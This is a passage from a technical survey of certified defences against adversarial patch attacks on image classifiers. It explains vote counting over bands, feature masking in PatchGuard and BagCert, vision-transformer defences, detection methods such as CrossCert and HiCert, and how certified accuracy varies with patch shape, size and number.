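bands of width s. Because the bands wrap round, this holds at the edges too. The patch leaves the other 24 of the 32 votes alone, so a simple count can recover the right answer.

For each band the patch touches, the attacker can at most take one vote from the leading class and give one to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. A patch that touches eight bands can shrink the lead by at most 16, so any larger lead is safe.

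A lead of exactly 16 is safe only if the leading class wins ties. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in the dataset's list. The full condition for class c to be safe is that, for every other class c′,

votes for c ≥ votes for c′ + 2(m + s − 1) + t

where t is 1 if c comes after c′ in the list, and 0 otherwise. In CIFAR-10, "cat" comes before "dog". Suppose 24 bands vote "cat" and eight vote "dog". An attacker who flips eight votes produces a 16–16 tie, and the defence still returns "cat". If 24 bands vote "dog" and eight vote "cat", the same attack makes the defence return "cat", which is now wrong. But if one of the eight "cat" bands had abstained, "dog" would have led by 17 and survived by 16 votes to 15.

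Derandomized smoothing takes its name from an older technique that classifies many random variations of an image and returns the most common answer. Levine and Feizi had previously used that technique against attackers who change scattered pixels, showing the network a random selection of pixels each time. This is a poor choice against a patch. On an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps it 25% of the time. A block or band also shows the network a recognisable piece of the picture.

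A second advantage of bands is that there are few of them. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an MNIST image, so a defender can only sample them and has to allow for sampling error. With 32 bands, the defender can count every vote. On CIFAR-10 validation images, exact counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%, with each version using its best band width.

In the final test on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 27 percentage points higher than Chiang and colleagues had achieved, it lost far less clean accuracy, and it took 2.5 GPU-hours to train instead of 15.4. It was the first of these methods to certify ImageNet images, although only 13.9% of them, against 42×42 patches on 299×299 images. The interval method still did better on MNIST.

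### Networks whose features see only a small region

Running a network 32 times per image is wasteful, because a convolutional network already computes features for different regions in a single pass. But in ordinary networks those regions are very large. Each final feature of a ResNet-50, for example, depends on an area of up to 483×483 pixels, which is larger than a typical input image, so a patch anywhere can affect every feature.

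Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had introduced a network with much smaller regions, called BagNet, in 2019. They wanted to make the network's decisions easier to interpret, and they shrank the regions by replacing many 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Three patch defences use networks of this kind. The number of features a patch can reach, along each axis, is

(p + r − 1)/t, rounded up,

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the region each feature sees, and t the distance between neighbouring regions. With t = 1, this is the formula for bands.

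PatchGuard, an earlier defence than PatchGuard++ by Xiang, Mittal and two colleagues, used a BagNet. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 192×192 pixels, so a 5×5 patch became 30×30. Each feature depended on a region of 17×17 pixels, and neighbouring regions started eight pixels apart. The patch could therefore affect (30 + 17 − 1)/8 = 5.75, rounded up to 6, features along each axis, or 36 of the 484 in total.

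A patch that can affect only a limited number of features can still change the network's answer, because a single feature can carry an enormous score. When Xiang and Mittal's team attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with patches covering 3% of the image, the share of features that favoured a wrong class rose by only 24.5 percentage points, but the network misclassified 99.9% of images. Networks usually average the scores from all features, and the patches produced a few scores large enough to dominate the average.

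Clipped BagNet, which Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, limits each feature's class scores to between −1 and 1. If the patch reaches k features, the attacker can at most set the true class's score to −1 and a rival's to 1 in each of them. The true class is therefore safe if its total score over the other features exceeds every rival's by more than 2k. In PatchGuard's evaluation, this method certified only 9.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches.

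**Masking features.** For each class, PatchGuard slides a window over the feature grid, finds the window with the most evidence for that class, and discards it. The window is as large as the area a patch can reach. PatchGuard then predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

To see why this works, let t be a wrong class's evidence outside the area the patch reaches, and e the evidence the attacker creates inside it. The discarded window contains the most evidence of any window, so it contains at least e. What remains is at most

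t + e − e = t.

However large the attacker makes e, the wrong class's final score is no higher than its score from outside the patch's reach. The proof relies on PatchGuard first setting all negative scores to zero.

The true class can lose evidence twice, first when the attacker erases everything within the patch's reach, and again when the defence discards the strongest remaining window. Suppose six features in a row each give "cat" a score of 3 and "dog" a score of 1, and a patch can reach two neighbouring features. The attacker erases 6 of the 18 points for "cat" and the defence discards another 6, which leaves 6. "Dog" keeps at most 4 points, however high the attacker raises its scores, because the defence discards its strongest window too. Since 6 is more than 4, the image is certified.

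With a BagNet, PatchGuard certified 47.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Part of the gain over Clipped BagNet came from training the network with its strongest region masked; with conventional training, PatchGuard certified 31.7%. Its best CIFAR-10 result, 57.7%, came from applying the same masking to the predictions from Levine and Feizi's four-column bands. The BagNet's 17×17 regions of the enlarged image are less than three pixels wide at the original scale, which is often too little to recognise anything.

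*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) presented BagCert, which turns every regional score into 0 or 1, as in a vote, and adds them up. It also replaces Levine and Feizi's condition with a more precise one that counts votes separately for each patch placement.

An example from the PatchGuard paper shows the difference. Suppose eleven regions in a row vote as follows, where C is correct and W is wrong:

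C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by eight votes to three, and a patch can reach any three neighbouring regions. Levine and Feizi's condition requires a lead of more than six, so the lead of five is too small. But any three neighbouring regions include one that is already wrong, so the attacker can turn at most two correct votes. The worst attack leaves six correct votes and five wrong ones, and the correct class still wins.

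For each placement, BagCert checks that the true class leads by more than R votes among the regions outside the R that the patch can reach. In the example, the patch can reach three regions and the other eight always vote six to two, so the lead of four is large enough. On the same network, this condition certified about three percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than the older one.

Metzen and Yatsura also trained the network directly to produce a large vote lead. Each feature of their strongest network depended on a 7×7-pixel region of the original image, so a 5×5 patch could affect 121 (11 × 11) of the 1,024 votes. The network achieved 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy.

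Their proof still assumes that the attacker can set every vote within reach. They suggest that interval bounds could show which of those votes a patch can change. This would combine the two kinds of analysis but require extra computation.

### Smoothed vision transformers

In 2022, Salman, Jain and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's bands and proof but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer (*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*). A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring positions in each layer, so it has to process the large blank area around a band. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and can compare any two of them in every layer, so it can leave out completely blank squares. This saves most of the computation and hardly changes its accuracy.

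On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 86.4% clean and 59.0% certified accuracy with four-column bands. A vision transformer of similar size reached 88.4% and 63.8%, and a larger one 90.8% and 67.6%. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the transformers' lead.

The patch size for these figures is unclear. Salman and colleagues label them as results for 4×4 patches, but the figures they list for older defences are those the PatchGuard paper reports for 5×5 patches. A 4×4 patch touches seven bands instead of eight, so it is slightly easier to certify against. This difference may explain some of the apparent gain over older defences, but not the gain over ResNets in the same experiment.

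The improvement was larger on ImageNet. Against patches covering 2% of the image, the largest transformer reached 38.3% certified accuracy and 69.3% clean accuracy, while the best earlier certified accuracy in the comparison was PatchGuard's 26.0%. Widening the bands from 19 to 37 pixels at test time raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. The network's accuracy without a defence was 81.8%.

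Some of the vision transformers' advantage over ResNets came from the training settings. The 2021 preprint of *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* reports that training a ResNet-50 on 37-pixel bands instead of 19-pixel ones raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18% to 27%. The transformer of similar size gained only about one point from wider training bands, but the ResNet was still six points behind it.

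### Comparing the results on CIFAR-10

The table compares the methods against 5×5 patches.

| Defence | How it limits the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Bounds every neuron | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Clipped BagNet | Caps each regional score | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | Counts votes from bands | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard, using bands | Discards the strongest window | 84.6% | 57.7% |
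| BagCert | Counts votes at each placement | 86% | 60.0% |

The figures for derandomized smoothing come from PatchGuard's evaluation. Levine and Feizi's own test gave 57.6%, 0.1 points below PatchGuard, so the two are about equal on this dataset. BagCert's lead is small, but it also has higher clean accuracy. The gaps to Clipped BagNet and interval bound propagation are far too large to be due to chance.

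Minority Reports certified 62.1% of CIFAR-10 images at its middle setting, with 90.6% clean accuracy, but only for detection. All the defences in the table certify the correct label, so the higher figure doesn't make Minority Reports a stronger defence than BagCert.

With the band method, detection needs a smaller lead than recovery. An attacker with a 5×5 patch can shift the lead by at most 16 votes, so recovery requires a lead of 16 or 17. Suppose the defender instead raised an alarm whenever the winning class led by eight votes or fewer. A clean image on which the true class leads by nine would pass. The attacker could give a rival class a lead of at most seven on that image, which would trigger the alarm. Detection would therefore need a lead of only nine, although the defence would reject every clean image with a smaller lead.

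A recovery certificate is also a detection certificate, so BagCert would score at least 60.0% for detection. Its detection score could be above or below the 62.1% for Minority Reports.

### Which approaches are still in development?

Most new certificates for image classifiers in 2025 and 2026 use masks, including the detection method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, CertMask by Lyu and colleagues, and MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends patch certificates to images with several labels, such as a street scene containing both a car and a dog. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and can use any certified defence for single labels. Jacob and colleagues chose PatchCleanser, which they call the state of the art.

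Vote counting alone is now mainly a point of comparison. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against several patches at once, criticises derandomized smoothing for its lower clean accuracy, its extra computation and its assumptions about the patch's size and placement. The objections about accuracy, computation and size are fair, but Levine and Feizi's theorem covers every placement of a single patch.

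*AuditVotes* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that classify graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. A defender divides the graph into parts, classifies each part and takes a majority vote, so a limited number of changed links can affect only some of the votes. PatchCURE still uses small regions to limit how many features the patch can reach, then applies PatchCleanser's double masking to those features.

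Researchers are still working on ways to bound what happens inside a network. In November 2026, Nakagawa and colleagues published a verification method for handwritten digits that has the same aim as interval bound propagation but tracks how neurons vary together, which intervals do not capture.

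## Why do images fail to be certified, and what raises the fraction?

All of these methods leave some images uncertified. The reasons are easiest to see with the simplest masking detector, which raises an alarm unless every masked copy gets the same label as the whole image. In their 2025 paper on certified detection, Zhou and colleagues ran this detector on ImageNet with 36 masks and a vision transformer. It certified 69.3% of images against patches covering 2% of the pixels. The network misclassified another 17.5% even without a mask or patch. For the remaining 13.2%, it labelled each whole image correctly but mislabelled at least one of its masked copies.

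A masked copy of an image often gets the wrong label because the mask hides the part that identifies the object. The image then loses its certificate, but a patch that fools the classifier may or may not exist. If none exists, the proof failed because it assumes the attacker has more control than any one patch allows. A finer proof can help only with these images. For the others, the developer has to change the network or the defence.

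### How many uncertified images can be attacked?

With 5×5 patches, the interval-bound networks of Chiang and colleagues had 66.1% accuracy under attack and 62.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 29.1% and 24.9%. The roughly 4% of images that withstood the attack but were not certified may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak to find a patch that changes the prediction.

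Even a perfect analysis of these networks would have certified only about four percentage points more of the images, because the network is known to give a wrong answer on all the other uncertified ones. This estimate is rough, because with only 400 attacked images, each figure for accuracy under attack has a margin of error of about four and a half points.

Chiang and colleagues trained these networks to have tight interval bounds, so the small gap does not mean that such bounds are accurate on ordinary networks.

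McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many uncertified images are safe, but they reported no test of this. The closest test comes from Zhou and colleagues, who attacked the agreement detector on 500 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each image, they started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 gradient steps. After every step, they checked whether the patched image got a wrong label without raising an alarm.

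With 32×32 patches on 224×224 images, they report that the attack succeeded on almost all the uncertified images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but on only a little over a quarter of those from GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Many of the uncertified traffic-sign images may therefore have been safe.

Part of the difference comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. They make up 57% of the uncertified images on ImageNet but only about a tenth on GTSRB. On such an image, the attacker only has to prevent an alarm, because the label is already wrong. But the attack succeeded on more than 25% of all ImageNet images, and the network misclassifies only about 17.5%, so the attack must also have succeeded on many images that the network classified correctly.

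More traffic signs could be vulnerable than the test suggests, because the attack computed its gradients from the undefended network and ignored the detector. The results also may not carry over to Minority Reports, because it classifies hundreds of masked copies, whereas an attacker has to mislead the network on at most 35 to get past the agreement detector.

### What the masks hide

Zhou and colleagues also looked at ImageNet photographs whose masked copies the network misclassified with high confidence. One shows a combination lock. With a mask over the dial, the network labels it "padlock" with 0.95 confidence. Another is labeled "flagpole" in the dataset but also contains a church. With a mask over the flag, the network labels it "church" with 0.96 confidence. Both of the network's labels reasonably describe what is still visible.

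More training might not fix such cases, and an attacker might be able to exploit them by covering the dial with a picture of plain metal. But the mask also hides pixels that the patch does not cover. With 64×64 masks and a 32×32 patch, three quarters of the hidden pixels are unaltered, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a future defence could use them.

### Networks that cope with missing regions

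The PatchCensor defence of Huang and colleagues relies on a vision transformer's ability to leave out parts of an image. The transformer divides the image into squares of 16×16 pixels, which exchange information through a step called attention. PatchCensor blocks attention to a group of neighbouring squares, so the rest of the network receives nothing from them. This avoids covering the squares with a grey block, which the network could misclassify as an object.

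An adversarial patch that is w pixels wide can touch at most

w/16, rounded up, + 1

squares along each axis. For a 32-pixel patch this is three, so PatchCensor leaves out 3×3 squares at a time. A 224×224 image has 14×14 squares, which gives 12×12 = 144 positions for the mask. If all 144 predictions match the prediction for the whole image, the image has a certificate.

To see how much the transformer contributed, Huang and colleagues adapted Minority Reports to use the same number of mask positions with a ResNet-50. The two networks were almost equally accurate on complete ImageNet images (81.8% for the transformer and 80.6% for the ResNet), but the transformer certified 67.2% of images and the ResNet 56.0%. The table gives certified accuracy on four datasets, including Food-101 (photographs of dishes), against patches covering 2% of the image, with and without further training on randomly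 masked images.

| Dataset | Transformer, no masked training | Transformer, masked training | ResNet-50, no masked training | ResNet-50, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 68.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet | 67.2% | 69.4% | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Food-101 | 72.3% | 67.6% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB | 40.9% | 70.3% | 22.0% | 48.4% |

Masked training helped most on traffic signs. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a sign fills most of its picture, so a mask is likely to hide part of it. On Food-101, masked training made the transformer worse, and its accuracy on complete images also fell, from 86.5% to 83.4%. The training settings may not have suited the transformer.

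Random masks often cover regions that have little effect on the classifier's prediction. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training* (2023), Saha and colleagues instead trained on the masks that most degraded the network's predictions. Saxena and colleagues applied a similar idea to traffic signs by giving extra weight to masks over the centre.

A larger transformer does not necessarily certify more images. Huang and colleagues compared three sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images, without masked training, and the smallest certified the most. How a network is pretrained seems to matter more than its size. ViP (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) uses the same transformer design as PatchCensor, but pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct pictures with many squares missing. Zhou and colleagues ran both defences in their 2024 paper on CrossCert, and ViP certified 74.0% of ImageNet images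 while PatchCensor certified 66.2%. On CIFAR-100, ViP certified 78.3% and PatchCensor 72.7%, even though ViP's network was less accurate on complete images (89.7% against 92.6%).

The accuracies on complete images include correct predictions that raise an alarm. Both defences raise an alarm whenever the masked predictions disagree, so every correctly classified image without a certificate triggers a false alarm. The untuned PatchCensor labels 81.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 67.2% both correctly and without an alarm.

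Small objects are harder for all of these methods, especially those that count votes from small regions. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32×32 to 20×20 pixels and padded them back to full size. A 5×5 patch can then cover 6.3% of the shrunken picture, compared with 2.4% of the original. PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%, PatchGuard's from 53.2% to 10.8%, and derandomized smoothing's from 51.9% to 1.0%.

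For most of the shrunken images, the top class's lead under derandomized smoothing fell below the about 16 votes needed for a certificate. Even at the original size, the images that this method classified correctly but could not certify often involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. A strip four pixels wide often doesn't contain enough detail to tell them apart.

### Cross-checking two defences

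CrossCert, by Zhou and colleagues, runs two recovery defences on the same image, PatchCleanser and one that counts votes from bands. It returns PatchCleanser's label but raises an alarm if the other defence disagrees.

In the basic version of CrossCert, a recovery certificate from PatchCleanser is enough for certified detection, because no patch can then change the label. A certificate from the vote count is also enough if both defences give the clean image the same label. For example, if both output "cat" and only the vote count has a certificate, a patch may change PatchCleanser's label to "dog", but the vote count will still output "cat". CrossCert then raises an alarm because the labels differ.

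The full version can also certify images that neither defence can certify alone. For each patch placement, it lists the wrong labels that an attacker might be able to force on each defence. If a patch in one corner could change PatchCleanser's answer only to "dog" and the vote count's only to "fox", the two defences could never agree on a wrong label for a patch there. If the two lists share no label at any placement, any patch that changes the label triggers an alarm.

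The lists come from the clean image alone:

- An attacker may be able to force a wrong label on PatchCleanser if the network already predicts that label under one or two masks that together cover the patch.
- An attacker may be able to force a wrong label on the vote count if that label's votes from outside the patch's reach, plus all the votes within reach, equal or exceed the true class's votes from outside.

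PatchCleanser can also fall back on the most common label when no mask passes its second-round test. The first rule doesn't cover this case, so CrossCert raises an alarm. This could happen even on patched versions of images with a recovery certificate, because the original algorithm sometimes returns the correct label through the fallback. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by testing every mask in the second round, instead of only those whose predictions differ from the most common label.

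On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser alone certified recovery for 57.8% of images. The basic cross-check certified detection for 61.1%, and the full version for 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4%, the three figures were 88.7%, 90.8% and 91.6%. The full version's finer analysis added about two points on ImageNet and less than one on CIFAR-10. Moving from PatchCensor to ViP added nearly eight points on ImageNet, and both certified more images than CrossCert.

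Unlike those two detectors, CrossCert can also guarantee for some images that no allowed patch will change the label or trigger an alarm. This guarantee, which Zhou and colleagues call "unwavering certification", holds when both of CrossCert's defences certify the same label. It applied to 39.5% of ImageNet images and 67.7% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Certifying images whose masked copies disagree

The agreement detector can't certify an image if even one masked copy gets the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the network labels 50 in most masked copies but 100 in some. An attacker can put a patch under one of the masks that produce a 100. That copy is already labeled 100, so if the patch makes the network label every other copy 100 too, all the labels agree and the detector raises no alarm.

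Their method, HiCert, uses the confidence of each masked prediction to catch such attacks. It raises an alarm in either of two cases:

- a masked copy gets a different label from the whole image;
- a masked copy gets the same label as the whole image, but with a confidence below a threshold τ.

Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, conf(x) its confidence in that label, x_M the copy of x under mask M, and y the true label. HiCert certifies x if

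conf(x_M) < τ for every mask M with f(x_M) ≠ y.

HiCert's condition does not restrict the confidence of masked copies that have the true label. The condition therefore holds whenever all the masked copies have the true label, so HiCert certifies every image that the agreement detector certifies.

To prove the guarantee, suppose that x meets the condition and that a patched version x′ gets a wrong label. At least one mask covers the whole patch, so the prediction under this mask is the same as it was for the clean image. There are three possibilities:

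1. The masked prediction is the true label. It differs from the wrong label of x′, so HiCert raises an alarm.
2. The masked prediction is wrong, but differs from the label of x′. HiCert again raises an alarm.
3. The masked prediction is the same wrong label as that of x′. Its confidence was below τ on the clean image and still is, so HiCert raises an alarm.

Suppose that τ is 0.8 and the network classifies the covered copy of the 50 km/h sign as 100 with a confidence of 0.6. The attacker can make the network classify every other copy as 100 with high confidence, but the covered copy's confidence stays below τ and triggers the alarm. If that confidence were 0.95, as for the padlock, the attack might succeed, so the image would get no certificate.

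HiCert's guarantee is stronger than that of CrossCert and PatchCensor, which covers only patches that change the network's label. For a certified image, HiCert must raise an alarm on any patched version that the network mislabels, even if the network gave the clean image the same wrong label. It can therefore certify images that the network misclassifies. At τ = 0.8, such images made up 11.9% of all ImageNet images, while the agreement detector certified no misclassified images. HiCert also raises an alarm on the clean versions of these images, which is useful because the network mislabels them.

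The table shows ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the image. The second and fourth columns are shares of all images, and the third is a share of the images the network classifies correctly.

| Detector | Correctly classified and certified | False alarms on correctly classified images | Correctly classified, certified and no alarm when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement detector | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
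| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 30.9% | 57.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report the second column as certified accuracy. At τ = 0.9 it is 0.1 points below the network's accuracy on complete images, but HiCert raises an alarm on five out of six correctly classified images. At τ = 1 HiCert would both certify and raise an alarm on every image.

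McCoyd and colleagues count an image towards certified accuracy only if its clean version raises no alarm. By that measure, shown in the last column, HiCert certifies fewer images than the agreement detector. It can never certify more, because if HiCert raises no alarm on a correctly classified image, all the masked copies have the true label, so the agreement detector certifies the image too. The additional images that HiCert certifies all trigger an alarm even without an attack.

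These certificates can still be useful. The agreement detector also raises an alarm on the clean 50 km/h sign, but a patch can turn that alarm into a wrong label with no alarm. HiCert rules this out. In one comparison on ImageNet, it withstood the attack described earlier on 94% of images at τ = 0.8, while the agreement detector withstood it on 67.2%. Whether this protection is worth the extra alarms depends on how well the fallback system handles them.

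PatchGuard++ does the opposite and ignores low-confidence predictions. With the same network and τ = 0.8, it raised false alarms on only 0.7% of correctly classified ImageNet images and certified 42.4% of all images. For 39.6% of images, PatchGuard++ returns the correct label without a certificate, while HiCert certifies them but raises an alarm.

### Counting the attacker's votes only once

Some applications show several answers, such as a shopping app that lists the five products most similar to a photograph. For these, a top-k certificate guarantees that the true class stays among the top k labels under any allowed patch. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier analyses of vote-counting defences greatly overestimate the attacker's power in this setting, and they proposed CostCert as an alternative.

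Suppose that 17 bands cast nine votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat", and the patch can reach three of the "panda" votes. That leaves "panda" with six votes outside the patch's reach. With the other three, "dog" could reach seven and overtake it, and so could "cat". Earlier analyses compare the true class with one rival at a time, so they treat third place as possible for "panda" and certify it only for the top three.

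But the attacker can't give the same three votes to both rivals. "Dog" and "cat" each need two more votes to tie with "panda", or four in total. The attacker has only three, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two.

The overcounting is much worse with many classes. If a patch can reach Δ votes, comparing the true class separately with each of ImageNet's 999 other classes in effect gives the attacker 999Δ votes. Checking every way to divide the votes would avoid this but is impossible, because a 32×32 patch can reach 50 bands, and there are about 10⁸⁶ ways to divide 50 votes among 999 other classes.

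CostCert only needs to find the cheapest successful attack. For each patch placement, it counts the votes outside the patch's reach and works out how many rivals are already level with the true class or ahead of it. Call this number a. To push the true class out of the top k, the attacker has to bring at least k − a more rivals level with it. The cheapest choice is the k − a rivals closest behind, at a cost of

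Σ (votes for the true class − votes for the rival)

where the sum runs over those rivals. If this cost is greater than Δ at every placement, the image has a top-k certificate. If k or more rivals are already level or ahead at any placement, it has none. The analysis counts ties as losses for the true class, so the guarantee holds however the defence breaks them.

On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, CostCert certified 66.4% of images for the top five labels, while the older pairwise analysis certified 52.1%. Both used the same network and votes, so the 14.3-point gain is due entirely to the better count. For the top two, the figures were 52.8% and 47.2%. For a single label, both certified 41.0%, because the attacker then needs only one rival label to catch up and there is nothing to overcount.

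## What happens with larger, oddly shaped or multiple patches, and what does certification cost?

The certificates described so far cover one patch, usually square, up to a stated size. They give no guarantee against a patch one pixel too wide, a long thin strip, or two stickers at once. A defender can prepare for these attacks too, but will usually certify fewer images, need more computation, or both.

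### Patches of other shapes

A certificate against 5×5 squares covers a disc five pixels across, but not a line one pixel wide and 25 pixels long, even though the line has the same area as the square.

McCoyd and colleagues can adapt their masks to any patch shape they know in advance. They shift the shape by −1, 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically, and use the union of the nine shifted copies as the mask. As with the 7×7 mask, nine neighbouring mask positions then hide the patch completely. For a w×h rectangle, the union is a (w + 2)×(h + 2) rectangle. A 1×25 line requires a 3×27 mask, which hides 81 pixels, compared with 49 for the 7×7 mask. A defender who expects both horizontal and vertical lines needs a second set of masks.

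*PatchCleanser* considers an attacker who may use any rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image, or 501 pixels. Thousands of rectangles meet this limit, from 1×224 strips to 22×22 squares, but each fits inside at least one of six rectangles (height × width): 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5.

The proof is by cases on the patch's height. If a patch is 6 to 12 pixels high, its width is at most 501/6 = 83.5, so it fits inside the 12×83 rectangle. If it is 13 to 23 pixels high, its width is at most 501/13 ≈ 38.5, so it fits inside the 23×38 rectangle. The other four cases work the same way.

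The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six rectangles and runs double-masking with all the masks together. Certification must then also check pairs of masks with different shapes. The six rectangles each contain between 780 and 1,120 pixels, so the masks have to hide considerably more than the patch.

The table shows the certified accuracy that *PatchCleanser* reports for 500 images from each dataset, with a vision transformer.

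| Allowed attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 92.6% | 96.6% | 68.2% |
| One 2% square | 91.2% | 95.6% | 63.2% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 82.6% | 91.8% | 49.8% |
| Two 1% squares | 76.6% | 89.2% | 45.8% |

Letting the attacker choose the patch's shape lowered certified accuracy by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. Doubling the area of a square patch lowered it by only 1.4 and 5 points, respectively. With 500 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to about four points, so only the small differences are uncertain.

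Adding the extra shapes did not lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 99.4% with the rectangles and 99.0% with the 1% square. With more masks in the set, a mask that produces a wrong minority label is less likely to pass the second-round test.

### Shapes without masks

With interval bound propagation, the defender can change the shape without changing the classifier. The analysis simply gives the full brightness range to a different group of pixels. Chiang and colleagues took networks trained against squares and calculated new certificates for other shapes. These are the results for their largest networks against patches of about 25 pixels:

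| Dataset | Square | Parallelogram | Diamond | Line | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.7% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 25.1% |

The rectangle column gives the worst result among several rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels than the square. On CIFAR-10, training against squares protected the network almost as well against diamonds and lines. On MNIST, certified accuracy against lines was 27 points lower than against squares. Chiang and colleagues attribute the drop to lines overlapping less with the squares used in training. Another possible reason is that a long line can cross several strokes of a digit.

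They also considered an attacker who may change any k pixels, adjacent or not. A pixel's brightness can change by at most 1, so k pixels can change a first-layer neuron's input by at most the sum of its k largest weights, ignoring their signs. The defender uses this sum to bound the first layer and ordinary interval bounds for the remaining layers. A network trained this way had 95.2% clean accuracy on MNIST and 86.8% certified accuracy against changes to any ten pixels. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 37.0% and certified accuracy was 25.6%. This certificate covers patches of any shape and number, as long as they total at most ten pixels.

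### Two patches

A single mask cannot hide two patches in opposite corners, so *PatchCleanser* treats every pair of masks as one combined mask, and at least one of these combinations hides both patches. The second round of double-masking adds another pair, so certification requires the classifier to be correct under every combination of up to four masks, or up to 2K masks for K patches.

With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations of one or two, but 66,711 combinations of up to four. Four masks also hide much more of the image than one or two. Against 22×22 patches, which cover about 1% of a 224×224 image, each mask measures 55×55 pixels, so four can hide 24% of the image. This helps explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.6% against two 1% squares but 91.2% against a single 2% square.

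### Larger patches, and wrong guesses about size

*PatchCleanser* also reports how certified accuracy on ImageNet changes with the size of a single square patch. It always uses 36 masks, so the masks must grow with the patch.

| Patch | Share of image | Mask | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2% | 64×64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90×90 | 32% | 46.1% |
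| 112×112 | 25% | 130×130 | 65% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 80% with masks for the 112×112 patch. No defence could certify every image against a patch that large, because it can cover the whole object. But two masks hide far more of the image than the patch does, so the method itself causes some of the failures to certify. Derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet certified no images once the patch reached 96×96 pixels.

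The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and the certificate depends on the masks built for that size. A defender who prepares for 64×64 patches therefore certifies 46.1% of images, even if attackers only use 32×32 patches. With masks for 32×32 patches, the figure would be 62.1%. Overestimating the patch size barely affects clean accuracy.

Underestimating the patch size is more dangerous. If the patch is even one pixel wider than planned, an attacker may be able to place it where no mask fully covers it. Any prediction could then be affected, so the proof no longer applies.

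### How many masks does a defence need?

Minority Reports moves its mask one pixel at a time, so it classifies 484 masked copies of an MNIST image and 676 of a CIFAR-10 image. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the mask would be 34×34 pixels and have 191 possible positions along each axis, or 36,481 in total. Han, Xu and colleagues estimate in *ScaleCert*, their 2021 paper on a detection method, that this takes about 49 seconds per image on a V100 data-centre graphics processor.

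The defender can save work by moving the mask s pixels at a time. A mask m pixels wide can start at m − p + 1 different points and still cover a patch p pixels wide. Since there is a mask at every s-th pixel, at least r masks along the axis are sure to cover the patch, away from the image's edges, if

m − p + 1 ≥ r · s, or m ≥ p + r · s − 1.

When r = 1, this is PatchCleanser's minimum mask width, p + s − 1. Saxena and colleagues use it for 5×5 patches on 32×32 traffic-sign images. With a stride of 5, 36 masks of 9×9 pixels cover every placement.

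Minority Reports needs three covering masks along each axis, or nine in total. With r = 3, the masks must be p + 3s − 1 pixels wide, which is 7 for a 5×5 patch and a stride of 1. For larger strides, McCoyd and colleagues use p + 3s, which is one pixel wider than necessary. They reason that p + 2s is enough if the patch lines up with the stride, and add another s in case it does not.

One example uses CIFAR-10 at twice the resolution, with a 10×10 patch, a 16×16 mask and a stride of 2. This takes 625 classifications, slightly fewer than the 676 for the original images. With a stride of 1, it would take 2,809.

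Covering each patch nine times prevents a single stray prediction from causing a false alarm, but it takes a lot of computation on large images. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, 36 masks of 64×64 pixels can cover every placement once. To cover every placement nine times with masks of the same size, the defender must reduce the stride from 33 pixels to 11, which requires 256 masks. Keeping the stride at 33 would require 130×130 masks, each of which hides a third of the image.

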